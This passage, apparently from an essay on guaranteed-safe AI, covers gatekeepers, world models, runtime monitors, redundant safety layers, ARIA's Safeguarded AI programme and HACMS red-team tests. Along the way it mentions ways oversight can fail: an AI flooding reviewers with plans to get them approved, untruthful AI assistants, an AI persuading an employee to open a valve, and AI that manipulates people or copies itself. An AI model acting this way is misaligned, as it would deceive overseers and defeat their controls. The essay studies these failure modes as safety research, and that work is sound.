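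This is a serious problem for approval, because an explanation that omits a condition hides what the reviewer should check. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of research on explainable AI that found a similar pattern, in which people performed very badly even when their trust and reported understanding rose. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the postconditions in the 2026 experiment. Newer models probably write better explanations, but people may then have even less reason to read the formula.

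Favourable ratings from experts do not show that a specification is right. In a user study for *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 computer science students trained in a specification language rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference versions. The students rated how well the specifications helped them understand a program and captured its purpose. The study did not test whether they would notice a faulty specification.

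A slower, more structured review seems to work better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, reviewed 300 formal problem statements without help from AI. They compared each part with the written problem by answering a fixed list of questions. To record an error, they had to produce a test case that exposed it, a written explanation and a corrected version. The review found errors in 21 of the problems, and an attempt to prove one of the others correct revealed one more. Nobody knows how many errors both methods missed, so the reviewer's accuracy is unknown. The confirmed error rate was highest for the easy problems, at 9.7%, against 5.5% for the hard ones, so reviewers should not hurry through the parts that look simple.

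AI can help more safely by giving reviewers something they can test. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi conclude in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) that a good set of tests could make AI-written specifications much more reliable. The grid company could collect records of past blackouts and check that its specification forbids each one, but a new kind of plant would have no such records to check against.

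AI can also reduce how much people have to read. Lahiri describes a tool that looks for *invariants*, which are conditions that must always hold across a module of a program. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. For the grid, "every hospital has power" could replace a separate requirement for each line and switch that supplies a hospital, and a doctor could understand it.

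Dalrymple anticipated the objection that people judge formal statements badly even when they are only a few hundred lines long. He replies in an early draft that the best specifications may turn out to be surprisingly short, and that careful review can work on a huge scale. He says that at least three people had reviewed each of Google's several billion lines of code. He also expects AI assistants to help, but warns that reading their output cannot replace understanding the formal text, because the assistants are often untruthful.

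The comparison with Google is only partly reassuring, because programmers can run their code, see it fail and fix what the reviewers missed. If a specification omits a limit on catastrophes, there may be no visible problem until a catastrophe happens.

### When approval adds protection

Human approval is most useful when reviewers know something that the specification and world model leave out, and have time to use it. Reading 300 requirements carefully once, at 123 seconds each, would take just over ten hours. A company has time for that before it deploys an AI, or whenever someone changes the specification, but not when a plan must start within minutes. A reviewer who sees only a summary and a valid certificate adds no check beyond the certificate.

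Ammann hopes that verified AI will eventually work in fields that now require human oversight at every step. If it does, people will probably stop approving each plan. This would lose little protection for routine plans, provided that reviewers examined every change to the specification and a sample of the plans. Individual approval matters more for rare, irreversible actions, such as opening a dam fully. That can usually wait a day for review, and a river ecologist might remember the old mine upstream, which the specification may have omitted.

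The ecologist would be a poor judge of the formulas, so a company also needs an expert in temporal logic, who may know nothing about the river. The company should tell each of them which part of the decision is theirs. Otherwise, each may assume that the other has checked for pollution.

Reviewers also need a reason to look for faults. An employee who refuses a harmless plan costs the company money and has to explain why, while one who approves a harmful plan can cite the certificate in their defence. The company could correct for this by secretly adding faulty specifications to the ones under review and rewarding reviewers who catch them. The share of planted faults they catch would also indicate how reliable their approval is. If they miss half, a regulator should give their approval little weight.

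Reviewers must be able to refuse a plan without causing a disaster. If refusing would black out the region, they will approve almost anything. A good fallback controller keeps the grid running while reviewers ask questions. If the deadline passes without a decision, the plan should lapse, because otherwise the AI could get plans approved by submitting them faster than anyone can read them.

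## When every layer relies on the same world model

A reviewer who watches a simulated plan sees the world model's predictions. The verifier uses the same predictions to check the plan against the general limits and the task specification. If the world model leaves out whatever makes a plan dangerous, all three checks can miss the danger. Engineers call this a *common-mode failure*, in which one fault disables several safety layers at once.

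Suppose the chemical plant relines its solvent tank. The new lining reacts with the solvent above 45 °C and gives off a poisonous gas. Nobody at the plant knows this, so the world model doesn't include the reaction. The AI proposes a schedule that warms the solvent to 48 °C.

| Layer | Question | Answer according to the world model |
|---|---|---|
| General limit on added deaths | Does the schedule make deaths more likely? | No |
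| Task specification | Does the liquid stay below 60 °C, with no fumes in the air? | Yes |
| Human review | Does anything look wrong in the simulation? | No, the tank is warm and the staff are well |
| Check on the fallback controller | Could cold water still bring the tank back to a safe state? | Yes |

The schedule passes every layer but poisons the staff. A chemist who had read about the lining could still reject the schedule, because that knowledge comes from outside the model. Without such a person, four approvals provide little more assurance than one.

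### How a rare shared error outweighs common separate ones

Dalrymple and colleagues give the usual reason for adding layers. If two components fail independently, each at most once in n uses, they fail together at most once in n² uses. By the same rule, three independent layers that each miss 1% of hazards would together miss one in a million.

Now suppose that for one hazard in a thousand the world model lacks the mechanism that causes it, and that this defeats all three layers. The chance that a hazard gets through is then

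0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.001001,

or about one in a thousand. The shared error is only a tenth as common as each layer's own misses, yet it makes the combination a thousand times worse. A fourth layer that used the same model would reduce the total by about 0.1%. Halving the model's error rate would halve it.

Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because each would still catch about 99% of hazards. Testers have to try the same hazards on every layer and count the ones that all of them miss. They could also delete a known mechanism from a copy of the world model, submit a plan that is dangerous because of that mechanism, and see which layers still block it.

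The 2024 paper's bound on the confidence that a proof can justify, (1 − ε)ⁿ, applies to all the layers together. If the chance of a model error (ε) is at most 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps (n), the bound is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. The actual probability of safety may be higher, because a model error may not cause harm, but the proof does not show that it is.

To support a general limit of one in a million over 1,000 steps, ε would have to be about one in a billion. Airliners have to meet a similar standard, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at about one critical failure in a billion hours.

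Limiting the deployment to 100 steps would raise the bound to 99%, but this helps only with errors that become more likely over time, such as a valve wearing out. The model omits the lining's reaction from the start, so verifying a new plan every 100 steps would produce the same wrong answer each time.

### Experiments on whether failures are independent

Software engineers tested whether redundant systems fail independently long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method makes software far more reliable if the versions seldom fail on the same input.

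In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students could not discuss the task with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

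Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests. But programs failed on the same test about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and on two tests eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds. The specification did not cause the faults, since researchers had already corrected it after an earlier experiment.

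Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had rejected the assumption that versions fail independently only for one fairly small program, and had said that the method might still be useful.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the entry test.

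| Result over a million tests | Students, 1986 | AI coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

Many of the AI programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did not prevent this. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

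Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct an error that most of the programs in a group share.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Having five programs vote raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model.

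Building a world model is more like forecasting than like programming to a fixed specification, and errors overlap there too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical of human forecasters. If n forecasters make errors of equal size with correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves this fraction of the error variance:

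ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

For three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, that is 47%. For the three AI models it is 85%, and adding more models like them could never bring it below 77%.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or underlying architecture. If one leading AI writes a plant's world model and another audits it, the auditor will therefore probably overlook many of the same things. If the lining's reaction appears nowhere in the scientific literature, neither AI is likely to suggest it.

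### Where verified systems go wrong

Even a program that handles only data needs assumptions about its surroundings, which in this case are mostly other software. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Researchers had proved all three correct. In more than eight months of work, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs:

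- 11 were in the code that connects the verified program to the network and the operating system.
- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in the specifications.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, although mature unverified systems have many bugs in theirs. But some of the proofs' assumptions were false. One system, Verdi, assumed that each request would arrive in a single piece, so a request that arrived in two parts could crash the server. Another, Chapar, assumed a reliable network but sent messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. A duplicate could restore an old value, so a user might see the reply to a message but not the message itself.

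Two of the bugs in the verification tools could make an incorrect program pass. Every layer shares the verifier as well as the world model, so such a bug could affect all of them, although a small independent proof checker reduces this risk.

The faulty assumptions were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code, so testers knew where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing that code, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Engineers at the chemical plant could likewise focus their tests on the sensors, the valves and any material they had recently changed.

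In aviation, too, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), the system failures behind modern accidents came from requirements that did not cover every hazard, and no accident resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for instance, the designers had not properly addressed the danger of a fault in a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the airflow.

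Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find only three of them in the 2024 proposal for guaranteed-safe AI: describing the environment, writing safety requirements, and verification. They consider these three easier and less prone to failure than finding hazards and checking that the requirements address them. Proponents do have tools for finding gaps in a specification, but a tool that searches the histories allowed by the world model can't find a hazard the model omits. If the model leaves out the possibility that a lining gives off gas, for example, someone has to find that hazard by asking what the lining is made of.

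### Using more than one model

Designers can replace a single world model with a set of models and require a plan to be safe in all of them. This can cover some causes that nobody has identified. In the earlier forecast, the tank ended the hour between 38 and 49 °C. If the engineers added an unexplained heat source to the model, the schedule would still be provably safe as long as that source added less than 11 degrees. They would not need to know whether the heat came from a faulty heater or a chemical reaction.

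Covering the lining this way would also require including an unexplained source of gas in the models. If the engineers set no limit on the amount or toxicity of the gas, no schedule can pass. If they leave the source out, every model in the set has the same gap. The Bayesian guardrail has a similar weakness, because its guarantee assumes that the true theory is on its list.

Two teams could also build world models separately, with the gatekeeper passing only plans that meet the requirements in both. If each model misses 1% of hazards and the misses are independent, 0.01% of hazards get past both. If the second model misses 30% of the hazards that the first one misses, 0.3% get past both, which is still about three times better than one model. The experiments with programs make a moderate gain like this more plausible than the hundredfold gain from independent misses. The gatekeeper would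 also block more harmless plans. If each model wrongly blocked a different 10% of them, the plant would lose 20% of its harmless plans.

Testing cannot confirm that the overlap between the hazards two models miss is tiny. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs. If two models each miss one hazard in 10,000, independence implies that both miss one in 100 million. To be 95% confident that the joint rate is that low, testers would need about 300 million sample hazards without a joint miss. Bloomfield and Rushby call it naive to multiply the two failure rates.

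Bloomfield and Rushby also note that if the AI plans with one model and a guard checks its actions with another, the guard's model may be the faulty one when the two disagree. Treating every disagreement as a danger may therefore cause too many false alarms. Merging the information into a single model can also fail. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its radar and laser sensors classified her at various times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Because the classification kept changing, the software never correctly predicted her path.

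Knight and Leveson recommend learning from hardware designers, who study how components might fail together and change the designs to prevent it. At the plant, one team could derive a model from chemistry while another fitted a model to operating records and accident reports from other plants. If the accident had already happened somewhere, the second model might include the lining's effect even if no chemist had explained it. Building both models seems a better use of money than asking five AI models that learned from the same textbooks.

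### Relying on fewer assumptions

The fallback controller should depend on less than the AI does, so that one mistaken assumption is less likely to make both fail. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of nuclear power stations, where an ordinary control system runs the plant, a second system intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a third, held to the highest standard, shuts it down. The conventional last guard they recommend for AI does not use the AI's model of its surroundings.

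The tank's last guard could be a fuse that melts at 58 °C and cuts off the heater. It would work even if every equation in the world model were wrong. But a guard that uses little information detects few dangers. The fuse would not react to the gas, and in tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic emergency braking did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. A fallback controller can also depend on a false assumption of its own. If cold water made the lining's reaction worse, switching to the fallback would increase the harm.

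Some safety rules, such as "never set the heater above 7", need no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank having no world model highest on their scale for world models, because the specification must then hold in every possible world.

Such rules rarely specify outcomes. Turning on a heater leads to disaster in some possible world, so a verifier that had to rule out disaster in every possible world would approve nothing. Designers therefore restrict the AI's output, and they need some theory of the world to choose the restriction. The engineers picked 7 because they believed it was safe, but it was no longer safe with the new lining.

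### Detecting a wrong model while the system runs

A runtime monitor can catch some errors that every earlier check missed. At each step the world model predicts a range for the next observation, and the monitor checks whether the actual reading falls inside it. If the model is meant to be a sound overapproximation, a single reading outside the range proves that either the model or the sensor is wrong. The monitor then hands control to the fallback controller.

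When the model gives only probabilities, the monitor has to accumulate evidence. Suppose that, if the model is correct, 1% of readings should fall outside a certain band. With 60 independent readings an hour, five or more would fall outside it in only about one hour in 3,000, so five such readings in an hour are a good reason to raise the alarm.

Surprising observations can reveal things that the model lacks. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a self-driving car is tracking a vehicle some distance ahead. The vehicle disappears, although the model predicted that it would stay in view. The software can infer that something undetected is hiding the vehicle, add the unseen object to the model and change lanes early.

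Whether an alarm comes in time depends on how fast the harm develops. Suppose the tank is at 46 °C when a reaction missing from the model starts to heat it. The monitor reads the thermometer once a minute, and cold water takes three minutes to stop the rise.

| Extra heating per minute | Range allowed by the model | First reading outside the range | Peak temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 44 to 48 °C | 50 °C, after 2 minutes | 56 °C, which is safe |
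| 2 degrees | 40 to 56 °C | 58 °C, after 6 minutes | **64 °C** |
| 10 degrees | 44 to 48 °C | 56 °C, after 1 minute | **86 °C** |

The middle row shows a conflict between two of the remedies. A wider range makes the model less likely to be wrong, but it also delays the alarm when the model is wrong. A narrow range causes more false alarms. If a monitor checks 200 machines every minute, and each reading has a 0.1% chance of falling outside its range by luck, the operators will get an average of 288 false alarms a day and will probably start to ignore them.

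When an action is irreversible, such as releasing a modified microbe into a river, an alarm that goes off afterwards is too late to prevent the mistake, so the world model has to be right before the gatekeeper allows the action.

A monitor can also miss an error because it compares the model only with what the sensors record. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose sensors cannot pick out a white truck against clouds. The model therefore contains no truck, and its predictions match the sensor readings until the car hits the truck. Similarly, the thermometer readings at the plant would match the model's predictions while the lining gave off gas. A gas detector would help, but the engineers would need a reason to install one. They could instead monitor the health of the staff, which would cover many unknown causes, but the alarm would sound only after someone became ill.

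### Whether a monitored system deserves the word "guarantee"

Critics see a contradiction in these plans. One called runtime monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. A researcher who works on guaranteed-safe AI conceded that the name is a misnomer if the approach supplies only some of several imperfect barriers.

The 2024 paper itself is consistent. Dalrymple and colleagues would not need the bound (1 − ε)ⁿ if they thought the world model infallible, and they endorse "defence in depth". Similarly, cryptographers prove that a code is secure if a certain mathematical problem is hard to solve, and a bank that relies on the code still watches for fraud.

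The name "guaranteed safe" is still misleading, because most people who hear it will not ask which world model the guarantee refers to.

Proponents also repeat their reply to the coverage objection, which is that every safety method relies on assumptions and theirs are at least explicit. But only the assumptions written into a world model are explicit. The assumption that the lining and the solvent do not react appears nowhere in the model, and some of the false assumptions that Fonseca and colleagues found were also implicit.

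A written model makes omissions easier to look for. An outsider can go through its variables and ask what is missing, which nobody can yet do reliably with the weights of a large neural network. A proof also narrows the search for errors. If the verifier works, a plan that passes can violate its specification in reality only because the model is wrong or the equipment did not carry out the verified plan.

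Developers could avoid much of the confusion by publishing each guarantee with their estimate of the model's error and the evidence for it. The plant's managers would learn more from "safe in our model, which we are 90% confident will hold for 1,000 steps" than from "guaranteed safe", and they could ask how the developer got the 90% figure.

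## Restricting verified AI to narrow, valuable domains

Developers can estimate a world model's error much more accurately in some fields than in others. Grid engineers have decades of records on how power stations fail, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a particular person will react to a chatbot's advice. Proponents would therefore use verified AI only in fields where good models exist. Although this restriction checks nothing itself, it acts as a safety layer by keeping AI out of fields where every other layer would depend on a bad model.

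### Which uses qualify

Ammann looks for fields that are scientifically well understood, are not dominated by chaotic dynamics, and have outcomes that do not depend on individual people's choices. She thinks electricity grids, supply chains and research project management qualify, and she places special emphasis on critical software. She excludes chatbots because natural language is so open-ended that formally specifying safety seems infeasible.

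A grid serves people too, but their choices largely average out. Suppose a million homes each have a 10% chance of running a two-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. Nobody can predict whether a particular kettle is on, but the total will almost always be within 1% of 200 megawatts, provided the homes act independently. At half-time in a televised football match, far more kettles go on together, and a world model that treated the homes as independent would badly underestimate demand. The engineers have to include such shared causes in the model or allow for a much higher peak.

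Scientists do not need to understand every detail. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, but an approximation with three extra springs was good enough for the robot to beat most people. However, nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error, so although the simulation could train the robot, it could not support a safety guarantee.

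The table applies Ammann's conditions to six fields.

| Field | What a verifier can rely on | When individual choices matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic software | Exact rules for what each instruction does | When someone gives away a password |
| Electricity grid | Physics and records of past demand | When many people react to the same event |
| Drug supply chain | Records of stock, orders and delivery times | When buyers panic |
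| Clinical trial | Statistics on large groups of patients | When patients drop out |
| Epidemic | Partial knowledge of how the disease spreads | Throughout, because people change their habits as it spreads |
| Chatbot | Very little | In every conversation |

Two of the possible applications Ammann lists in the 2026 thesis, epidemics and clinical trials, are in the lower half of this table. She expects less from verification for scientific models. AI would help people build models that others can audit, and a verifier might check that a model is consistent without showing that it is correct. A consistent model of an epidemic can still be wrong about the disease, so officials could consult it but should not let an AI impose a lockdown based on it.

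Ammann also limits how capable the AI may be. She has in mind systems that could manipulate people or copy themselves to other computers, but not systems that could discover new physical principles by computation alone. Systems of the latter kind could exploit effects that no world model contains.

### How much valuable work that leaves

One critic asked how much economically valuable work consists of tasks a verifier can check. If the share is tiny, most companies will use unverified AI, and the restriction will protect only the fields easiest to protect.

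Ammann replies that although each application may be narrow, the method is general, so many applications together could cover a wide range of work. This is plausible for proof checkers and modelling languages, which work equally well for a grid and a warehouse. World models and task specifications are harder to reuse. A team that has modelled one drug warehouse can adapt the model to another, but would have to start almost from scratch for an airport.

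In his 2024 thesis, the original plan for ARIA's programme, Dalrymple imagines rival powers deciding whether to use superhuman AI only inside verified systems until they have defences against dangerous AI. He argues that they could rationally agree to this if the wait were shorter than 15 years and verified AI earned more than 5% of what unrestricted AI could. He thought people at the time expected about 30 years and 3%. He hoped a successful programme would change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, and that the true figures would then be 10 years and 20%, but these were targets, not estimates.

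Even if restricted AI provided 20% of the value of unrestricted AI, a country that broke the agreement could earn five times as much from AI as one that kept it. If it provided only 6%, the country could earn nearly 17 times as much. Governments would probably keep the agreement only if they believed that unrestricted AI might well destroy them too.

### Protection against AI that nobody restricts

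A gatekeeper on a grid's AI does not stop an unverified AI from attacking the grid from outside. Proponents reply that verified AI can reduce the damage by securing the systems that other AI would attack. An attacker needs a software flaw to break into a waterworks over the internet, and a proof can rule out whole classes of flaws at once. Ammann contrasts this with AI tools that find bugs one at a time, which are as useful to attackers as to defenders.

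A critic answered that better software security would be welcome but is not really a plan for AI safety. Others disagreed, because AI companies cannot yet stop a determined government from stealing their models. Keeping powerful AI under control requires running it on secure computers, which is a good reason to count secure software as safety work. But secure software does not help when an attacker works through people, as an AI might if it could not hack a waterworks and persuaded an employee to open a valve instead.

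In its 2026 call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA limits its claim to "pure cyber" attacks, which work solely by sending data to a machine. It estimates that these account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest comes from methods such as tricking employees or tampering with a supplier's products. Perfect software would therefore leave 60–70% of today's costs in place, and attackers would probably switch to the methods that still worked.

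### ARIA's programme and its change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the main attempt to show that verified AI can do valuable work. Dalrymple, its first director, wanted it to end with a demonstration in at least one narrow field. The AI had to be more effective and more robust than existing operations, and its full deployment had to be worth billions of pounds. The candidate fields were balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, improving clinical trials and allocating channels in 5G phone networks.

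Dalrymple designed each of the programme's three parts to answer a doubt:

- Teams working on modelling tools would show that people can specify safety in the real world.
- A machine-learning group would show, in simulation, that an AI with proven safety limits can outperform one without them.
- Teams working on applications would show that organisations will actually use such AI.

ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit for the machine-learning part, and funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare proposals. It cancelled the award in November 2025. Dalrymple told ARIA in an interview that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He said general-purpose models would therefore soon have most of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, and he thought ARIA would probably have rejected every proposal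 anyway.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine British teams had received ARIA funding to develop safety guarantees for AI in critical settings. ARIA let these projects continue but dropped a larger second round it had planned. It had wanted to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. It had also hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but now considers that hope mistaken.

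Ammann, who took over as director, set out the new plan in the 2026 thesis. The £18 million goes to modelling and proof tools, and cybersecurity comes first now that a timely international agreement on gatekeepers looks less likely. Dalrymple gives two reasons for the new emphasis. The first is that AI may change society sooner than he had assumed, so the programme has to make a difference sooner, and feedback comes much faster in information technology. The second is that AI systems are becoming able to carry out long research projects on their own, and people will need tools to oversee that work. Ammann still hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme ends in late 2027, and she expects others to build the most important applications after that.

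The results ARIA highlights from the original applications are preparatory. The SAILS team, led by Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes and identified promising uses for verified AI. It is now working with companies to build and test products. The interviews give some idea of the work needed to enter one new field, which matters for Ammann's claim that many narrow applications will add up.

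ARIA's programme will now put most of its effort into a different question, though not because verified control of a grid or a supply chain had failed. Still, nobody has yet shown that such control works at the scale Dalrymple wanted.

The change also alters the purpose of the restriction to narrow domains. In 2024, Dalrymple hoped that governments would allow very powerful AI to act only in fields where a gatekeeper could check it. If unrestricted AI is available to everyone, the restriction only identifies where people can trust a proof and no longer keeps AI out of dangerous fields.

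### What verified software has withstood

The best evidence comes from software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what every other program can reach. Its developers proved that the code does exactly what its specification requires. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the kernel has about 10,000 lines of code and the proof about 480,000. The kernel took two person-years to design and write, and the proof took another 11. The developers also spent nine person-years on better proof tools. ARIA gives a figure of about 27 person-years for verifying the kernel.

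seL4, which has a proof, is nearly as fast as a similar kernel without one. A standard message between programs takes 227 processor cycles on seL4 and 206 on the other kernel.

HACMS, a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, put seL4 into vehicles. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now heads ARIA, so she has an interest in the programme's reputation, but the tests were demanding. The programme began by giving a red team of professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in all of them. While a small quadcopter was flying, the team made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

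Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software over 16 months. They proved that the new software makes no errors in its use of memory, which rules out many common attacks, and that it discards any message without valid credentials. The red team had another six weeks and full access to the code but could not break in.

In the next test, the quadcopter also carried an unverified camera program, because real vehicles always contain some unverified software. seL4 kept this program apart from the flight controls. Boeing set up the software of a helicopter that could carry two people in a similar way. This time the red team started with full administrator rights over the unverified part. In six weeks it could neither break out of that part nor disrupt the vehicles. During one flight, it attacked from inside the quadcopter and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.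 The helicopter's safety pilot noticed no difference in handling.

The researchers later added a verified *geofence*, which overrides any command that would take a vehicle out of a permitted area. Neither malware from a disloyal mechanic nor malware preinstalled on a camera could make the helicopter leave its area. The geofence is a simple gatekeeper that needs only the helicopter's position and the limits of its permitted area, so it could restrain an AI as well as it restrained the malware.

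These proofs depend on assumptions about everything outside the software. HACMS assumed that the hardware was correct and excluded attacks by people who could touch the vehicle, and an enemy could still have jammed the radio. Randomised tests of C compilers, the programs that translate C code into machine instructions, show where errors remain in verified software. John Regehr and colleagues found 325 compiler bugs with these tests. The few in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in a part that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. After about six years of processor time, the tests had found no case in which CompCert's verified core produced wrong code.

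### Using AI to verify more software

Verification on this scale took too much labor for most software. If every 10,000 lines needed 11 person-years of proof, a million lines would need 1,100. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that there were fewer than 5,000 experts in such methods worldwide.

AI has reduced the work needed to produce verified software. In a 2025 benchmark that ARIA cites, general-purpose models wrote verified programs from formal specifications for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Models have improved greatly since then, and Anthropic's work on 123 open-source libraries shows that AI can now prove useful properties of software that people already use. Specifications remain a weak point, because a model can satisfy a careless one with a useless program.

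ARIA is funding eight projects with £22 million to find out how far this approach can go. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The containment project is closest to the original idea of a gatekeeper, because a proof about the container can hold even if nobody understands the AI inside it. ARIA's essay *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* compares the effort the agency has in mind to the worldwide repair of software before the year 2000.

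ARIA's call describes eight-week cycles. A team spends six weeks building a component and proving its key security properties. An independent red team, which can follow the work from the start, then attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target. One week is much shorter than the six weeks HACMS allowed, but the attackers now have AI to help them and return every two months. ARIA includes red teams because a specification may be incomplete and real attackers may use methods the builders did not consider. The first projects were due to start in September 2026, and the work runs until November 2027.

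### Sharing one risk limit among many deployments

If Ammann is right that narrow applications will multiply, a risk limit for each one is not enough. Suppose society tolerates one catastrophe caused by verified AI per millennium, the limit Dalrymple has mentioned. This allows a total risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. If 1,000 deployments share it equally, each may have a risk of

(1/1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 1/1,000,000 per year.

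The deployments do not have to fail independently for this to work. If pᵢ is the yearly risk from deployment i, then

P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀₀₀,

even if one fault could cause several of them to fail together. Such a fault would make the catastrophe larger, though, and the limit on the number of catastrophes does not take this into account.

An allowance of one in a million per year is very strict for a system that makes many plans. The AI in the electricity example makes 2,190 plans a year, so the risk per plan could be at most about 1 in 2.2 billion. The example's limit of one in a million per plan would be more than 2,000 times too loose. Justifying a claim that the risk is as small as 1 in 2.2 billion would require an extraordinarily reliable world model.

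Equal shares are also wasteful, because an AI that controls a dam needs a larger risk allowance than one that schedules deliveries. A regulator would have to divide the total and keep some in reserve for newcomers. If the number of deployments grew to 10,000 and the shares stayed equal, each share would shrink to one in ten million per year. Existing operators would then have to prove a lower risk for systems they had not changed.

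### Deployments that affect one another

The sum above covers only catastrophes that some deployment's own verifier has counted, but two deployments can also cause one together that neither verifier has counted. Among 1,000 deployments there are 499,500 pairs. If each pair had a one in a billion chance per year of causing such a catastrophe, these interactions would add about 1 in 2,000 to the annual risk, which is half of society's allowance.

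Dalrymple's 2024 thesis gives examples of fields that affect each other. A lockdown changes how much electricity people use and when, and vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. He therefore wanted a modelling language in which experts in different fields could connect their models.

Engineers have a method for checking connected systems, called *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Each system comes with an assumption about what it will receive from outside and a guarantee about what others will observe. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out a general theory of it with funding from ARIA. In their basic case, let s be the system's state, i an input, u(s, i) the next state and v(s) what outsiders observe. The verifier proves two statements:

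- If s is safe and i meets the assumption, then u(s, i) is safe.
- If s is safe, then v(s) meets the guarantee.

Suppose one AI runs a waterworks and another runs the grid that powers it.

| System | It assumes that | It guarantees that |
|---|---|---|
| Waterworks | The grid will supply at least 5 megawatts | Its pumps will draw at most 8 megawatts |
| Grid | The pumps will draw at most **6 megawatts** | It will supply the pumps with at least 5 megawatts |

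Both certificates can be valid, but the systems are not safe together. In a drought the pumps may draw 8 megawatts, more than the grid's proof allows for. Capucci and Myers show that the connections need their own certificate. Every guarantee must be strong enough to meet the assumptions of the systems that depend on it. If the waterworks could guarantee that it would draw at most 6 megawatts, the combined proof would succeed.

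Each system relies on the other, but each guarantee depends only on the system's current state, so this argument is not circular. If both systems are safe now, both guarantees hold, so both will still be safe at the next step, and so on.

*Compositional Synthesis via a Convex Parameterization of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Ghasemi, Sadraddini and Belta, 2020) describes designing assumptions and guarantees as much harder than using given ones, especially when systems depend on each other in a circle. For example, a waterworks that promises to use less power may no longer be able to refill its reservoir, so its engineers would have to revise the reservoir's safety limits or add a generator. With hundreds of companies, each change could force others to revise their own promises. Capucci and Myers deal with the underlying mathematics and leave practical tools for later.

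The method also covers only the connections included in its model. Suppose 1,000 waterworks use similar AI to run their pumps when electricity is cheapest. Each verifier assumes that its plant is too small to affect the grid. When the price falls, every plant draws another 2 megawatts, and demand jumps by 2,000 megawatts. No cable or contract links one plant to another, so an engineer who modeled only such links would miss the danger.

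### Slow changes that no single deployment causes

A regulator who checked every connection could still miss a change that builds up over decades. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, including Ammann, argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI rebelling or seizing power.

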